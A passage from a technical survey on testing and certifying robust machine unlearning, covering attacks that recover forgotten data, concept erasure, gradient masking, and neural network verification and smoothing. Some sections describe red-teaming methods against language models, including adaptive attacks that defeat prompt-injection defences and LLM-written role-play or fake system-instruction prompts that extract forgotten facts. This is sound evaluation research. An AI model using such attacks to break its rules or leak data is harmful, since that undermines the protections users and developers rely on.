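With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can put the cat ahead of either rival, but not both at once. Setting a = b = 0.1 lowers the dog's lead to −0.2 but raises the ship's to 1.8. No other choice works either, because the terms in a cancel when the two leads are averaged, leaving 1 − 2b, which is at least 0.8 when b is at most 0.1. At least one rival is therefore always ahead of the cat, so the old label cannot return. The same argument works at every budget below 0.5. At 0.5, the attacker can reach a three-way tie by setting a = 0 and b = 0.5.

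Checking the rivals one at a time would have given a much weaker guarantee. The attacker can tie with the dog alone at a budget of 1/12 (about 0.083), so separate checks could guarantee robustness only below that budget.

In general, the proof consists of a weight λ_j ≥ 0 for each rival class j, with the weights adding up to 1. Let g_j(x) be the score of class j, w_j its list of weights in the model, and c the forgotten label. No perturbation within budget r brings the label back if

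Σ λ_j (g_j(x) − g_c(x)) > r · ‖Σ λ_j (w_j − w_c)‖₁.

The left side is the weighted average lead before the attack, and the right side is the most the attacker can reduce it. Whenever the attacker cannot reach the label, some set of weights satisfies this inequality. Anyone can check the weights with simple arithmetic, without trusting the software that found them.

This is an instance of duality, which pairs a minimisation problem with a second problem whose solutions each give a lower bound on the first problem's minimum. Optimization Lab's *Duality* proves that any nonnegative weights on the inequalities give a valid bound, and the choice of weights affects only how tight the bound is. *Screening Rules for Convex Problems* (2016) explains that the Frank–Wolfe gap also comes from duality.

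If the original model was certain that the photograph showed a cat, any output that ranks another class higher is more than 0.7 away from the original output in Euclidean distance. A proof that rules out the label "cat" therefore establishes the first condition of robust unlearning on that photograph for any tolerance up to 0.7.

### An attacker who reads the model's internal representation

The attacks so far change the input. An attacker can instead keep the images unchanged and examine the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. The attacker trains a probe, a small model fitted to predict from those numbers whether, say, an image belongs to the forgotten class. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did something similar when they refitted the last layer of their digit classifier.

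The attacker now controls the probe's weights instead of the pixels, so the relevant convexity is that of the probe's training loss. If the probe is linear and the loss is convex in its predictions, *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) shows that every such attacker fails exactly when the average representation is the same for every class. In that case, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, which ignores the representation. This holds for every convex loss, including the squared error and the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers.

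The proof rests on Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Take any linear probe, b + WX, and any convex loss L. Then

E[L(b + WX, Z)]
≥ E[L(b + W·E[X | Z], Z)]
= E[L(b + W·E[X], Z)].

The first step replaces each representation with the average for its class, which by Jensen's inequality cannot raise the expected loss. The second uses the assumption that those averages are all equal. The last line is the loss of a probe that always outputs b + W·E[X], so the original probe was no better than a constant.

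The converse is also true. If no linear probe beats a constant under the cross-entropy loss, the class averages must be equal. Belrose and colleagues call this state linear guardedness. A tester can check for it by computing the averages, without searching for a probe. The guarantee covers linear probes with weights of any size, so it has no budget.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) edits a representation to make the class averages equal. It first rescales the representation so that it varies equally in all directions, then deletes the directions in which the class averages differ and reverses the rescaling. With two classes, it deletes at most one direction. Of all the edits that make the class averages equal using a linear map plus a constant, LEACE changes the representation least in mean squared distance.

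Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on representations of short biographies from the language model BERT. After the edit, logistic regression could predict a person's gender no better than chance. A classifier trained on the edited representations to predict profession still reached 78.1% accuracy, down from 79.3% before the edit. An older method removes directions one at a time until a probe fails. In a separate test on parts of speech, it deleted 360 dimensions and still left some of the information readable, while LEACE deleted 17.

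### What equal averages leave open

A nonlinear probe can succeed where every linear one fails. For example, the representation might be a single number that is −1 for half the images of the forgotten class, +1 for the other half, and 0 for all other images. The average is 0 for both groups, so no linear probe can do better than a constant prediction. But a probe that squares the number gets 1 for every image of the forgotten class and 0 for every other image, so it makes no mistakes.

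The first step of the proof fails for this probe. A linear probe's average prediction for a class equals its prediction for the class's average representation. With squaring, the average prediction for the forgotten class is 1, but the prediction for its average representation is 0.

Even a linear score can be informative if the attacker is not minimising a convex loss. Suppose the score is −1 for two thirds of the forgotten images and 2 for the rest, and 1 for two thirds of the other images and −2 for the rest. Both averages are again 0, but the rule "forgotten if the score is negative" is right two thirds of the time on both groups. This does not contradict the theorem, because the number of wrong answers is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about scores that rank examples without classifying them.

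He and colleagues also stress that LEACE equalises the averages only on the data used to fit it. A logistic probe fully trained on that same data will give a constant answer by construction, so its failure is not evidence about new images.

LEACE can also fail when the attacker knows something else about each image, such as the diagnosis. In one experiment, a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube. Patients with a collapsed lung are much more likely to have one. LEACE equalised the average representations of patients with and without tubes, but the tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

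Invented numbers show how this can happen. Say that half the patients have a collapsed lung, and that 80% of them have a tube, compared with 20% of the other patients. The average value of one feature in each group is:

| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| No collapsed lung | −0.6 | 0 |

The overall average is 0.2 both for patients with tubes (0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6) and for patients without (0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0). But within each diagnosis, the averages differ by 0.6, and an attacker who knows the diagnosis can use that difference. He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead.

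Linear guardedness also doesn't prove robust unlearning in Xuan and Li's sense. It concerns averages over a class, while their condition applies to each forgotten example, and perturbing the images may make the averages unequal.

The rest of the network processes the edited representation nonlinearly, so later layers could reconstruct what LEACE removed from an earlier one. Belrose and colleagues therefore also apply it at every layer, refitting each time because an edit to one layer changes the input to the next. This still blocks only linear probes. They conjecture that protecting against nonlinear probes in general is infeasible without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the information in encrypted form, which no practical method could decode.

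## What does a failed attack show when the problem is not convex?

Every perturbation that an attacker tries gives an upper bound on the smallest reachable difference. Suppose the best one found, δ̂, brings the unlearned model's output to within 0.6 of the original. The minimum over the whole ball cannot exceed the value at a single point in it, so

m(x, r) ≤ h(δ̂) = 0.6.

If the tolerance is 0.6 or more, the model has failed. If the tolerance is 0.3, the question is still open, because the true minimum could be 0.59 or 0. A longer search can lower the upper bound, but it cannot provide the lower bound needed to prove that the model passes. For a neural network, that bound requires a separate calculation on the network itself.

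### A minimum that the search misses

Suppose the attacker can change only one value, by an amount δ between −1 and 1, and the tolerance is 0.3. Over most of that range, the distance h(δ) forms a shallow bowl whose lowest point is 0.6. Between 0.9 and 1 it drops steeply to 0.1, so the model is not robust. A downhill search that starts to the left of 0.9 slides to the bottom of the bowl and stops at 0.6. Only a search that starts in the last 0.1 of the range, which is 5% of it, reaches the true minimum. The probability that twenty random starts all miss it is

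0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

All twenty of the attacker's searches would then have ended at 0.6, and their agreement would look like good evidence that no lower value exists. The attacker would need 59 starts to bring the chance of missing the drop below 5%.

Extra dimensions make this much worse. If the drop occupies the same 5% of the range in each of ten dimensions, a random start lands in it with probability 0.05^10, or about 10^−13. The attacker would need about 30 trillion starts for a 95% chance of finding it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

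Real networks are usually easier to attack than this invented curve. Mądry and colleagues ran ordinary attacks from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might still exist.

In some of Xuan and Li's results, the search definitely missed perturbations that work. When they attacked individual CIFAR-10 photographs after unlearning with SalUn, the search recovered all 5,000 labels at a budget of 8/255 but only 4,999 at 16/255. Any perturbation allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one, so a working perturbation existed for the remaining photograph and the search did not find it. On Tiny-ImageNet, the number of labels recovered from the fine-tuned model also fell, by two, when the budget increased. Such misses are rare, but they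 would matter for a model with only one recoverable photograph.

### How much a failure is worth

Xuan and Li acknowledge that their search does not cover every perturbation, but write that "the absence of successful attacks strengthens the empirical evidence" for robustness. How much a failed attack strengthens that evidence depends on the attack's power, meaning the probability that it succeeds on a model from which the data can be recovered.

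Let p be the probability, before the attack, that the model is robust. The attack always fails on a robust model. On any other model it fails with probability 1 − power. Bayes' rule then gives

Pr[robust | attack failed] = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − power)).

| Attack power | Belief after failure, starting from 0.5 | Belief after failure, starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
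| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The last column may be more realistic for unlearning methods that take little compute, since all five that Xuan and Li tested on whole classes failed on all three data sets. If the chance of robustness starts at 0.1, it rises only to about one half even when a powerful attack fails.

The one-dimensional search with twenty starts has a power of 0.64 against that particular curve, so its failure would raise belief from 0.50 to 0.74. In the ten-dimensional version, twenty starts have almost no power, so a failure would leave belief at 0.50.

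Repeating a weak attack helps only if the repetitions can fail for different reasons. Five independent attacks, each with a power of 0.3, have a combined power of 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.83. If all five fail, a prior probability of 0.5 that the model is unrecoverable rises to 0.86. But if the attack has a power of 0.3 because it always works on 30% of recoverable models and never on the rest, four more runs add nothing, and the computation would be better used on a different kind of search.

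The search's power also depends on how many photographs are recoverable. Suppose it finds a working perturbation for each recoverable photograph with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If ten photographs are recoverable, it finds a perturbation for at least one of them with probability 0.97. If only one is recoverable, the probability is 0.3. A failure across the whole forget set is therefore good evidence that not many photographs are recoverable, but weak evidence that none are, which is what robust unlearning requires.

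### Testing the attack

An attacker can first test the attack on a positive control, a model from which the data is known to be recoverable. If the attack fails there, its failure on other models is no evidence that they are robust.

In the class experiment on CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned model can serve as a positive control for the retrained model. The same attack recovered nearly every label from the fine-tuned model, so it cannot have failed to recover any from the retrained model simply because it was broken. However, the fine-tuned model is an easy target, so success on it is only weak evidence that the attack would work on a model whose weaknesses are harder to find.

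A slower search can provide harder controls. Suppose a very long search, with many starting points and several optimisation methods, recovers 200 photographs. If the ordinary attack recovers 120 of those, its estimated power on each photograph is 0.6. That estimate is probably too high, because it leaves out recoverable photographs that the long search also missed.

An engineer could avoid this problem by training a model to return the forgotten label whenever a particular faint pattern is added to the image, then running the attack without revealing the pattern. A working perturbation is known to exist, so if the attack fails, it has missed one. But the result applies only to weaknesses like the one the engineer planted.

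### Attack settings that test nothing

A poor choice of attack settings can make every unlearning method look robust. Chen and colleagues attacked versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, by training them again on data that included the forgotten examples. This attack searches over weights instead of inputs, but its power matters in the same way. They varied the optimiser, which turns gradients into steps, and kept the learning rate, which scales those steps, at 0.0001.

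The table shows extraction strength, which is high if the model can complete an answer from a short opening and close to zero if it must be given nearly all of it first. RMU and NPO are both unlearning methods. RMU disrupts the model's internal representations of the text to be forgotten, and NPO trains the model to avoid the answers to be forgotten.

| Optimiser | Retrained | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
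| Before the attack | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 |
| SGD | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.096 |
| Adafactor | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.086 |
| AdamW | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| Adagrad | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 |

SGD, the simplest of these rules, recovered almost nothing from any model. A tester using only SGD could have reported that RMU resisted the attack completely, even though Adagrad raised the RMU model's score from 0.035 to 0.597. Adafactor failed because it damaged the models so badly that the RMU model's score for general usefulness fell from 0.581 to 0.274.

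Chen and colleagues disregard any setting that raises no model's score by at least 0.10. They count three of the five optimisers as failures, but AdamW also fails by this rule, because its largest rise is 0.099. AdamW is not generally weak, though. It brought the RMU model to 0.611 at a learning rate of 0.00002, but only to 0.047 at 0.000005. A tester therefore has to vary the learning rate as well as the optimiser.

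Their rule works only if at least one of the models is recoverable. If every model were robust, no score would rise and the rule would exclude every attack, even the strong ones. Including a control model already known to be recoverable avoids this.

### Models with nothing to recover

The state of the model can also be why an attack recovers little. Ataee and Triantafillou (*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, 2026) applied different unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, a larger language model, to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. They then gave eleven of the resulting models the same small amount of further training and measured how much accuracy rose on questions about that knowledge.

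| State after unlearning | Methods | Rise in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed but still working | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Collapsed | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0 to 1.2 |

The almost unchanged models and the collapsed models look the most resistant if judged only by the rise after the attack. But the almost unchanged models had not forgotten anything, so the attack had nothing to restore. The collapsed models had lost much of their general ability and answered the forgotten questions no better than chance.

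TRIAGE is a way to tell these cases apart from inside the model. It uses three collections of text: the forgotten subject, a neighbouring subject that the model should keep, and ordinary text from Wikipedia. For each collection C and each weight θᵢ, it calculates

Fᵢ(C) = average over the texts in C of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²,

where L is the loss. A large value means that the model's predictions on those texts are sensitive to that weight. TRIAGE then measures how much the whole list of values changed during unlearning, as a percentage of its original size.

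On ordinary text, the change was between 11.4% and 15.3% for the three collapsed models and at most 2.2% for the five that still worked. For the almost unchanged models, the change was at most 0.08% even on the forgotten subject. These gaps are clear, but they come from only eleven models based on one original.

Simpler measurements would also have caught both problems. Ataee and Triantafillou found that models that changed a lot on ordinary text had also lost much of their accuracy on general questions. Such models fail the retain condition, which a tester can check before running any attack. The almost unchanged models fail the other condition even with a budget of zero, because they still give the old answers.

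The small rises are misleading because robust unlearning depends on where the output ends up after the attack, not on how far the attack moved it. For example, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model, which lowered its accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions only from 58.3% to 56.2%. After the attack, accuracy had fallen further to 53.5%, so the attack appeared to have recovered nothing, but the model still had almost all the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove. They call this apparent robustness "vacuous".

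### A near-perfect score with frequent leaks

A standard benchmark score can also result from a weak test. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the invented authors in TOFU, then used four methods to make it forget two of them. One method, SimNPO, scored 0.999 out of 1 on Forget Quality. This metric is the p-value from a statistical comparison with a model trained only on the retain set, so a high score means the comparison found no difference. The comparison used 40 questions, which is too few to reliably detect anything but large differences.

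Gupta and colleagues then had a second language model write prompts to draw out the forgotten facts and revise the prompts that failed. The eight kinds of prompt included role-play, appeals to authority and multiple-choice questions. A third model compared each response with the correct answer and scored its leakage from 0 to 1. An attack counted as successful if the score was above 0.2.

The attacks succeeded 74.7% of the time on average against the SimNPO model, and 87.5% of the time against the model without any unlearning, which serves as a positive control. Unlearning therefore reduced the success rate by only about a seventh.

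The average also understates how many facts are recoverable, because an attacker needs only one kind of prompt to work. Against SimNPO, success ranged from 50% with multiple-choice questions to 85% with prompts that imitated system instructions, so at least 34 of the 40 answers could be recovered with some prompt. A tester who used only multiple-choice questions would have found 20.

However, a person who checked ten responses agreed with the automatic judge on only seven. The judge had counted two wrong answers as leaks and missed one full disclosure, which scored 0.190. With a judge like this, an attack can appear to succeed even on a robust model, so a recorded success no longer proves recovery.

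Some correct answers may not have come from memory either. The paper's main example of exact recovery is the birthplace of the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, Kuwait City, which a model that had never encountered him could guess from his name. Other leaks are much harder to explain as guesses. For example, one model reproduced a whole sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. As a negative control, a tester could give the same prompts to a model that never trained on the two authors, to find out how much of the 74.7% is guesswork or judging error.

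The researchers also asked the questions in seven other languages, without adversarial wording. Only 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%) counted as leaks. This could mean that translation is a weak attack or that the test could not detect the knowledge at all. The test used a different measure, word overlap with the correct answer, and there is no published rate for the original model to compare with those of the four unlearned models. All four had a rate of 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Word overlap would produce a similar pattern if the correct answers were in English.

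### Gradients that lead nowhere

A gradient search can fail even when the model is not robust. In the earlier two-pixel example, the search reduced the distance from 0.89 to 0.24 by moving the pixels to (0.60, 0.40). Now suppose the developer rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.05 before it enters the model. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect after rounding, so the gradient is zero and the search stays at the unaltered photograph, where the distance is 0.89. With a tolerance of 0.4, the model appears to pass.

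The image (0.60, 0.40) is still in the ball and still gives a distance of 0.24, so the model is no more robust than before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can find the same image in two steps by ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient and including it when running the model.

This is gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences against ordinary attacks that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. They also listed warning signs that the search, and not the model, is at fault:

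- random sampling finds perturbations that the gradient search missed;
- a single large step works better than many small ones;
- a larger budget does not increase the success rate;
- an unlimited budget does not bring it to 100%.

In unlearning, the test with an unlimited budget can reveal a faulty search only if a successful attack exists. If the forgotten item is one cat photograph, an unlimited attacker can replace it with another cat, so a search that still fails must be faulty. But if the developer has removed every aeroplane and retrained, there may be no image that the model labels "aeroplane", so even a good search could fail. This test therefore cannot show whether the zero recovery rate for retrained models in the class experiments reflects robustness or a weak search.

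Unlearning can mask gradients by accident. In experiments by Ataee and Triantafillou, gradient ascent multiplied the model's perplexity on the forgotten text by about 10^72. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so this probability had fallen below 10^−72. Standard single-precision arithmetic rounds numbers smaller than about 10^−45 to zero. An attack that tried to raise the probability directly would therefore get a gradient of zero and stall, while one that used its logarithm could continue.

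An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. One such attack got past Xuan and Li's autoencoder after an ordinary attack had failed.

The same problem has recurred with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompts designed to make a model break its rules or follow an intruder's instructions. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The failure of the original attacks was weak evidence of robustness because those attacks had little power against these defences.

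### Evidence from inside the network

Even a powerful attack on the pixels tests only changes to the input, so the forgotten information may remain in the network's internal representations when the attack fails. Someone with access to the model could then read it directly from those representations.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measured how much of this information remains in language models. They trained two linear probes, one on the original model's representations and one on the unlearned model's, to predict whether a text belonged to the forget set. They also required the probes to agree, so that the result would reflect only information present in both models. They call this shared information residual knowledge, but it is unrelated to the ratio of the same name that Hsu and colleagues use. They measure it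 in bits, and perfect prediction equals 1 bit if half of the texts are from the forget set.

For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.41 bits remained after gradient ascent, compared with 0.002 for a retrained model. A yes-or-no prediction that is right about 86% of the time carries 0.41 bits, and one that is right about 53% of the time carries 0.002. The retrained model is a useful negative control because its score should also have been high if the probes had only picked up differences in subject matter between the two groups of texts.

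These estimates are lower bounds on the information present, so a high score shows that information remains, but a low score does not show that it has gone. RMU had the lowest score of the five unlearning methods, 0.08 bits, but it leaked the most in tests by Gupta and colleagues, with an average attack success rate of 84.3%. Chen and colleagues, using Adagrad, also recovered more from RMU than from any other method. The three groups used Llama models of different sizes, so the comparison is not exact, but a low score from linear probes does not guarantee resistance to other attacks.

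The scores still help us decide how much to trust a failed attack. Across models and unlearning methods, Goel and colleagues found correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 between the remaining information and the success of attacks that retrain the model. A common test of whether data was in the training set gave correlations of only 0.39 to 0.51. A high score is therefore a reason to use a lower prior probability of robustness in Bayes' rule.

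Another approach is to compare the unlearned model's representations with those of retrained models. Retrained models differ from one another, so Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten of them on CIFAR-10 without one class to measure the normal range of variation. They checked whether unlearned models fell outside that range on six measures of similarity. An eleventh retrained model, held out as a control, was within the range on five measures and inconclusive on the sixth. Six of the seven unlearning methods produced models outside the range on every measure, and the seventh did so on four. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) instead compares changes in the representations of forgotten examples with changes in those of similar retained examples, to separate forgetting from a general shift in the model.

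Attacks and internal audits can give different results. An attack that retrained the model on five forgotten images failed in all three runs against Amnesiac, one of the methods Yong and colleagues tested, although three runs are too few to rule out a success rate as high as 63%. The audit still flagged Amnesiac on all six measures.

That result does not show that Amnesiac still remembers the images, because the audit detects only that a model differs from a retrained one, and the difference may come from damage as well as from memory. On a scale where 1 means that two models represent the forgotten images in the same way, retrained models score about 0.80 against each other. The original model scores 0.58 against them, and Amnesiac scores only 0.09. Amnesiac is therefore much further from the retrained models than the original is, even though the original was trained on the forgotten images.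 Yong and colleagues also caution that finding no sign of a difference on these measures, as with a model within the normal range, does not certify that the model has forgotten.

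## What can be proved about neural networks?

To prove that an unlearned network passes, one needs a lower bound on m(x, r), from a calculation on the network's weights that covers the whole ball at once. Together with the upper bound from an attack, it can settle the question. With a tolerance of 0.3, for example:

| Lower bound from the calculation | Upper bound from the attack | Result for this photograph |
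|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.60 | Passes |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | Fails |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | Undecided |

The model passes on the whole forget set only if every photograph has a lower bound above the tolerance, and it fails if even one has an upper bound at or below the tolerance. In an undecided case, a better attack might lower the upper bound, or a more careful calculation might raise the lower one. Making the bounds meet takes little computation for a convex problem, but for a network the gap can be wide, and closing it can take an impractical amount.

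Even a perfect bound covers only outputs, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that outputs cannot show that data are gone. These proofs are therefore better suited to the aim of blocking an output than to removing the data's influence.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

The cheapest lower bound uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L that limits how fast the output can change with the input:

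‖f_u(x + δ) − f_u(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖ for every δ.

If the unlearned model's output starts at some distance from the original, a perturbation of size r can bring it closer by at most L · r. Therefore

m(x, r) ≥ d(f_u(x), f(x)) − L · r.

With an initial difference of 1.2, a constant of 10 and a tolerance of 0.3, the right side stays above the tolerance for every budget r below 0.09, so the model provably passes at those budgets.

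That budget is measured in Euclidean distance. For a CIFAR-10 image, with colour values from 0 to 255, it guarantees safety only against changes of about 0.4 per value. Covering the usual change of 8 per value would require the constant to be below about 0.52.

An engineer can get a valid constant by finding the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch a change and multiplying these factors together. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) presents an efficient way to cap each factor, which also caps the product. The method was developed to bring an unlearned model closer to a retrained one, but the same constant would also work for certifying m(x, r).

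The product is often far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can double the length of a change, so the product is 4, but the two layers together never lengthen a change. The true constant is therefore 1, and using the product makes the certified budget a quarter of what it could be. Computing the true constant is impractical for large networks. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this is NP-hard even for a network with two layers, and that with three layers it is NP-hard even to estimate the constant to within a fixed factor.

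### Intervals and straight lines

Other methods follow the ball through the network layer by layer. Most networks use a simple function between layers, ReLU(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A tiny unlearned model with one input and two ReLUs is enough to compare the methods:

f_u(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between 0 and 1.

Suppose the original output was 1 and the tolerance is 0.3. The unlearned output rises from 0 to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 0.5. The smallest reachable difference is therefore 0.5, and the model passes.

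Interval arithmetic replaces each number in the calculation with a range. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. The largest possible difference between two numbers in those ranges is 1 − 0 = 1. This equals the original output, so the lower bound on m is 0 and the method proves nothing here.

The error arises because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same x. The first term reaches 1 only at x = 1, where the second is 0.5, not 0. Interval arithmetic takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, but errors like this accumulate from layer to layer. *BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) therefore avoids carrying intervals through a whole network.

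A tighter method keeps x in the formula and replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is never on the wrong side of it. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least α(x − 0.5), so

f_u(x) ≤ x − α(x − 0.5).

The right side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − α/2. The lower bound on m is therefore α/2. A slope of 0 gives the same useless bound as the intervals, a slope of 0.5 gives 0.25, and a slope of 1 gives the exact answer, 0.5. Any slope above 0.6 is enough to prove that the model passes.

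A convex relaxation uses several lines at once and lets each ReLU take any value in the region between them, which makes the search for the minimum a convex problem. The minimum it finds is a valid lower bound because the region always includes the true values, but it may be too low because the region also includes other values. If the first term in the example were ReLU(x − 0.25), the output would never exceed 0.25, but the relaxation would allow 0.375. The bound on the difference would then be 0.625, below the true value of 0.75.

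The best-known verification programs, including the CROWN family, are based on linear bounds, according to *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025).

### Splitting into cases

Exact verification removes the remaining error by dividing the inputs into cases in which every ReLU is either on or off. In the example, one split at x = 0.5 is enough:

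- For x up to 0.5, the second ReLU is off. The output is x, which is at most 0.5.
- For x from 0.5 up, both ReLUs are on. The output is x − (x − 0.5), which is exactly 0.5.

The output never exceeds 0.5, so it always differs from 1 by at least 0.5. An attack that tries any x above 0.5 finds a difference of exactly 0.5, so the two bounds are equal.

The split works only because the calculation keeps x in the formula. Plain intervals on the upper half still give ranges of 0.5 to 1 and 0 to 0.5, so the lower bound is 0. If the engineer cut the upper half into three equal pieces, plain intervals would prove that the model passes, because the error shrinks with the width of each piece.

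Practical verifiers combine both ideas. α,β-CROWN, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, checks whether a function F is positive everywhere in a box. It calculates a linear lower bound, splits the box if the bound is inconclusive, and repeats. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at the same time. For robust unlearning, one would set

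F(x′) = d(f_u(x′), f(x)) − t

and take the maximum-norm ball around the forgotten photograph as the box. The original output, f(x), is a fixed list of numbers, so the verifier has to analyse only the unlearned network.

Exact verification of ReLU networks is difficult because of the number of cases. A network with 50 undecided ReLUs can have 2^50 combinations of on and off, about 10^15. Deciding whether the box contains an input that breaks the condition is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed input quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites a proof that the problem is NP-complete even for the simplest networks, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is already hard with one hidden layer and one output.

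Froese and colleagues also put a minimum on the running time. A simple method examines every region of inputs on which the network is linear. For a network with ℓ layers, n ReLUs and d inputs, this takes roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, and they showed that no method could do much better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis were true. The hypothesis was that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic posted a separate refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The minimum running times depended on the hypothesis and have lost that support. The NP-hardness proofs did not use the hypothesis, so they remain valid.

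No one appears to have published a case of running a standard verifier on an unlearned model, although the condition fits the format these programs accept. The closest work is by Miksa and colleagues, who use interval arithmetic during unlearning to bound how much a single layer's response can change over a region of internal representations around those of the forgotten data. This bound protects what the model should keep, but it does not show whether the forgotten output can return.

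A verifier would also have to allow for rounding, because computers store weights and intermediate results with limited precision. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* that rounding has broken guarantees derived in exact arithmetic, including certificates of robustness. Their checks include rounding error in the bound, but the checks measure how far an unlearned model is from a retrained one, not how the unlearned model responds to perturbations.

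### Certifying a smoothed model

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. However, it certifies a smoothed version of f_u rather than f_u itself. The smoothed model makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs f_u on all of them and returns the most common label. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue et al., 2024) describes this method and applies it to noise in the weights, to limit what a classifier can learn from data that the owner altered before publishing it.

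With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, suppose that the label "dog" has a probability p of more than one half on noisy copies of a forgotten cat photograph. The smoothed model then still answers "dog" for every image within a Euclidean distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The label "cat" therefore cannot return within that distance. This is more than robust unlearning requires, since a change from "dog" to "ship" would be harmless.

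A tester has to estimate p by sampling, so the certificate comes with a confidence level. If σ is 0.25 and f_u outputs "dog" for 9,200 of 10,000 noisy copies, then p is at least 0.90 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified distance is 0.32. Certifying 5,000 forgotten photographs together with the same overall confidence requires a stricter margin for each one, but the distance falls only to 0.31. Testing them all takes 50 million runs of the network, and every later use of the smoothed model also takes many runs.

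A guarantee within a Euclidean distance of 0.32 translates to a maximum-norm guarantee of only about 1.5 steps per colour value on a CIFAR-10 image. The guarantee also doesn't apply to f_u itself, which may still classify an image well inside the certified distance as "cat".

### A certificate for forgotten concepts

An image generator converts each text prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change continuously, unlike the text itself. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026) uses embeddings to put an upper limit on how often a forgotten concept returns.

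They were responding to the problem that failed attacks are weak evidence of forgetting. In one experiment, they attacked three versions of the image generator SD-Turbo, each treated with a different method for removing sexual content. With 100 queries, the attacks never succeeded. With 10,000, the average success rates were 8%, 60% and 65%, and they were still rising.

The certificate bounds the probability p that a generated image shows the forgotten concept when the embedding is drawn from a stated distribution and the generator uses fresh random noise. This probability is averaged over embeddings, but robust unlearning concerns the worst input, for which the probability can be far higher.

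For each concept, the distribution starts from 600 prompts. The researchers fit a linear classifier that separates prompts about the concept from neutral ones, and take its weights as a direction. They then move each prompt's embedding along that one direction by random distances, near the point where a second classifier changes its mind about whether the concept is present. A third classifier checks the generated images. With 99% confidence,

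p ≤ a + b + e₁ + e₂ + 0.04.

Here a is the share of moved embeddings in which the text classifier no longer finds the concept, and b is the share of images in which the image classifier finds it. The error rates of these two classifiers are e₁ and e₂, and 0.04 allows for finite samples. The proof counts an embedding as a leak whenever it has lost the concept, which keeps the bound valid but makes it looser.

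For the generator SDXL-Turbo and violent images, before any unlearning, the calculation is

0.268 + 0.158 + 0.134 + 0.137 + 0.04 = 0.737.

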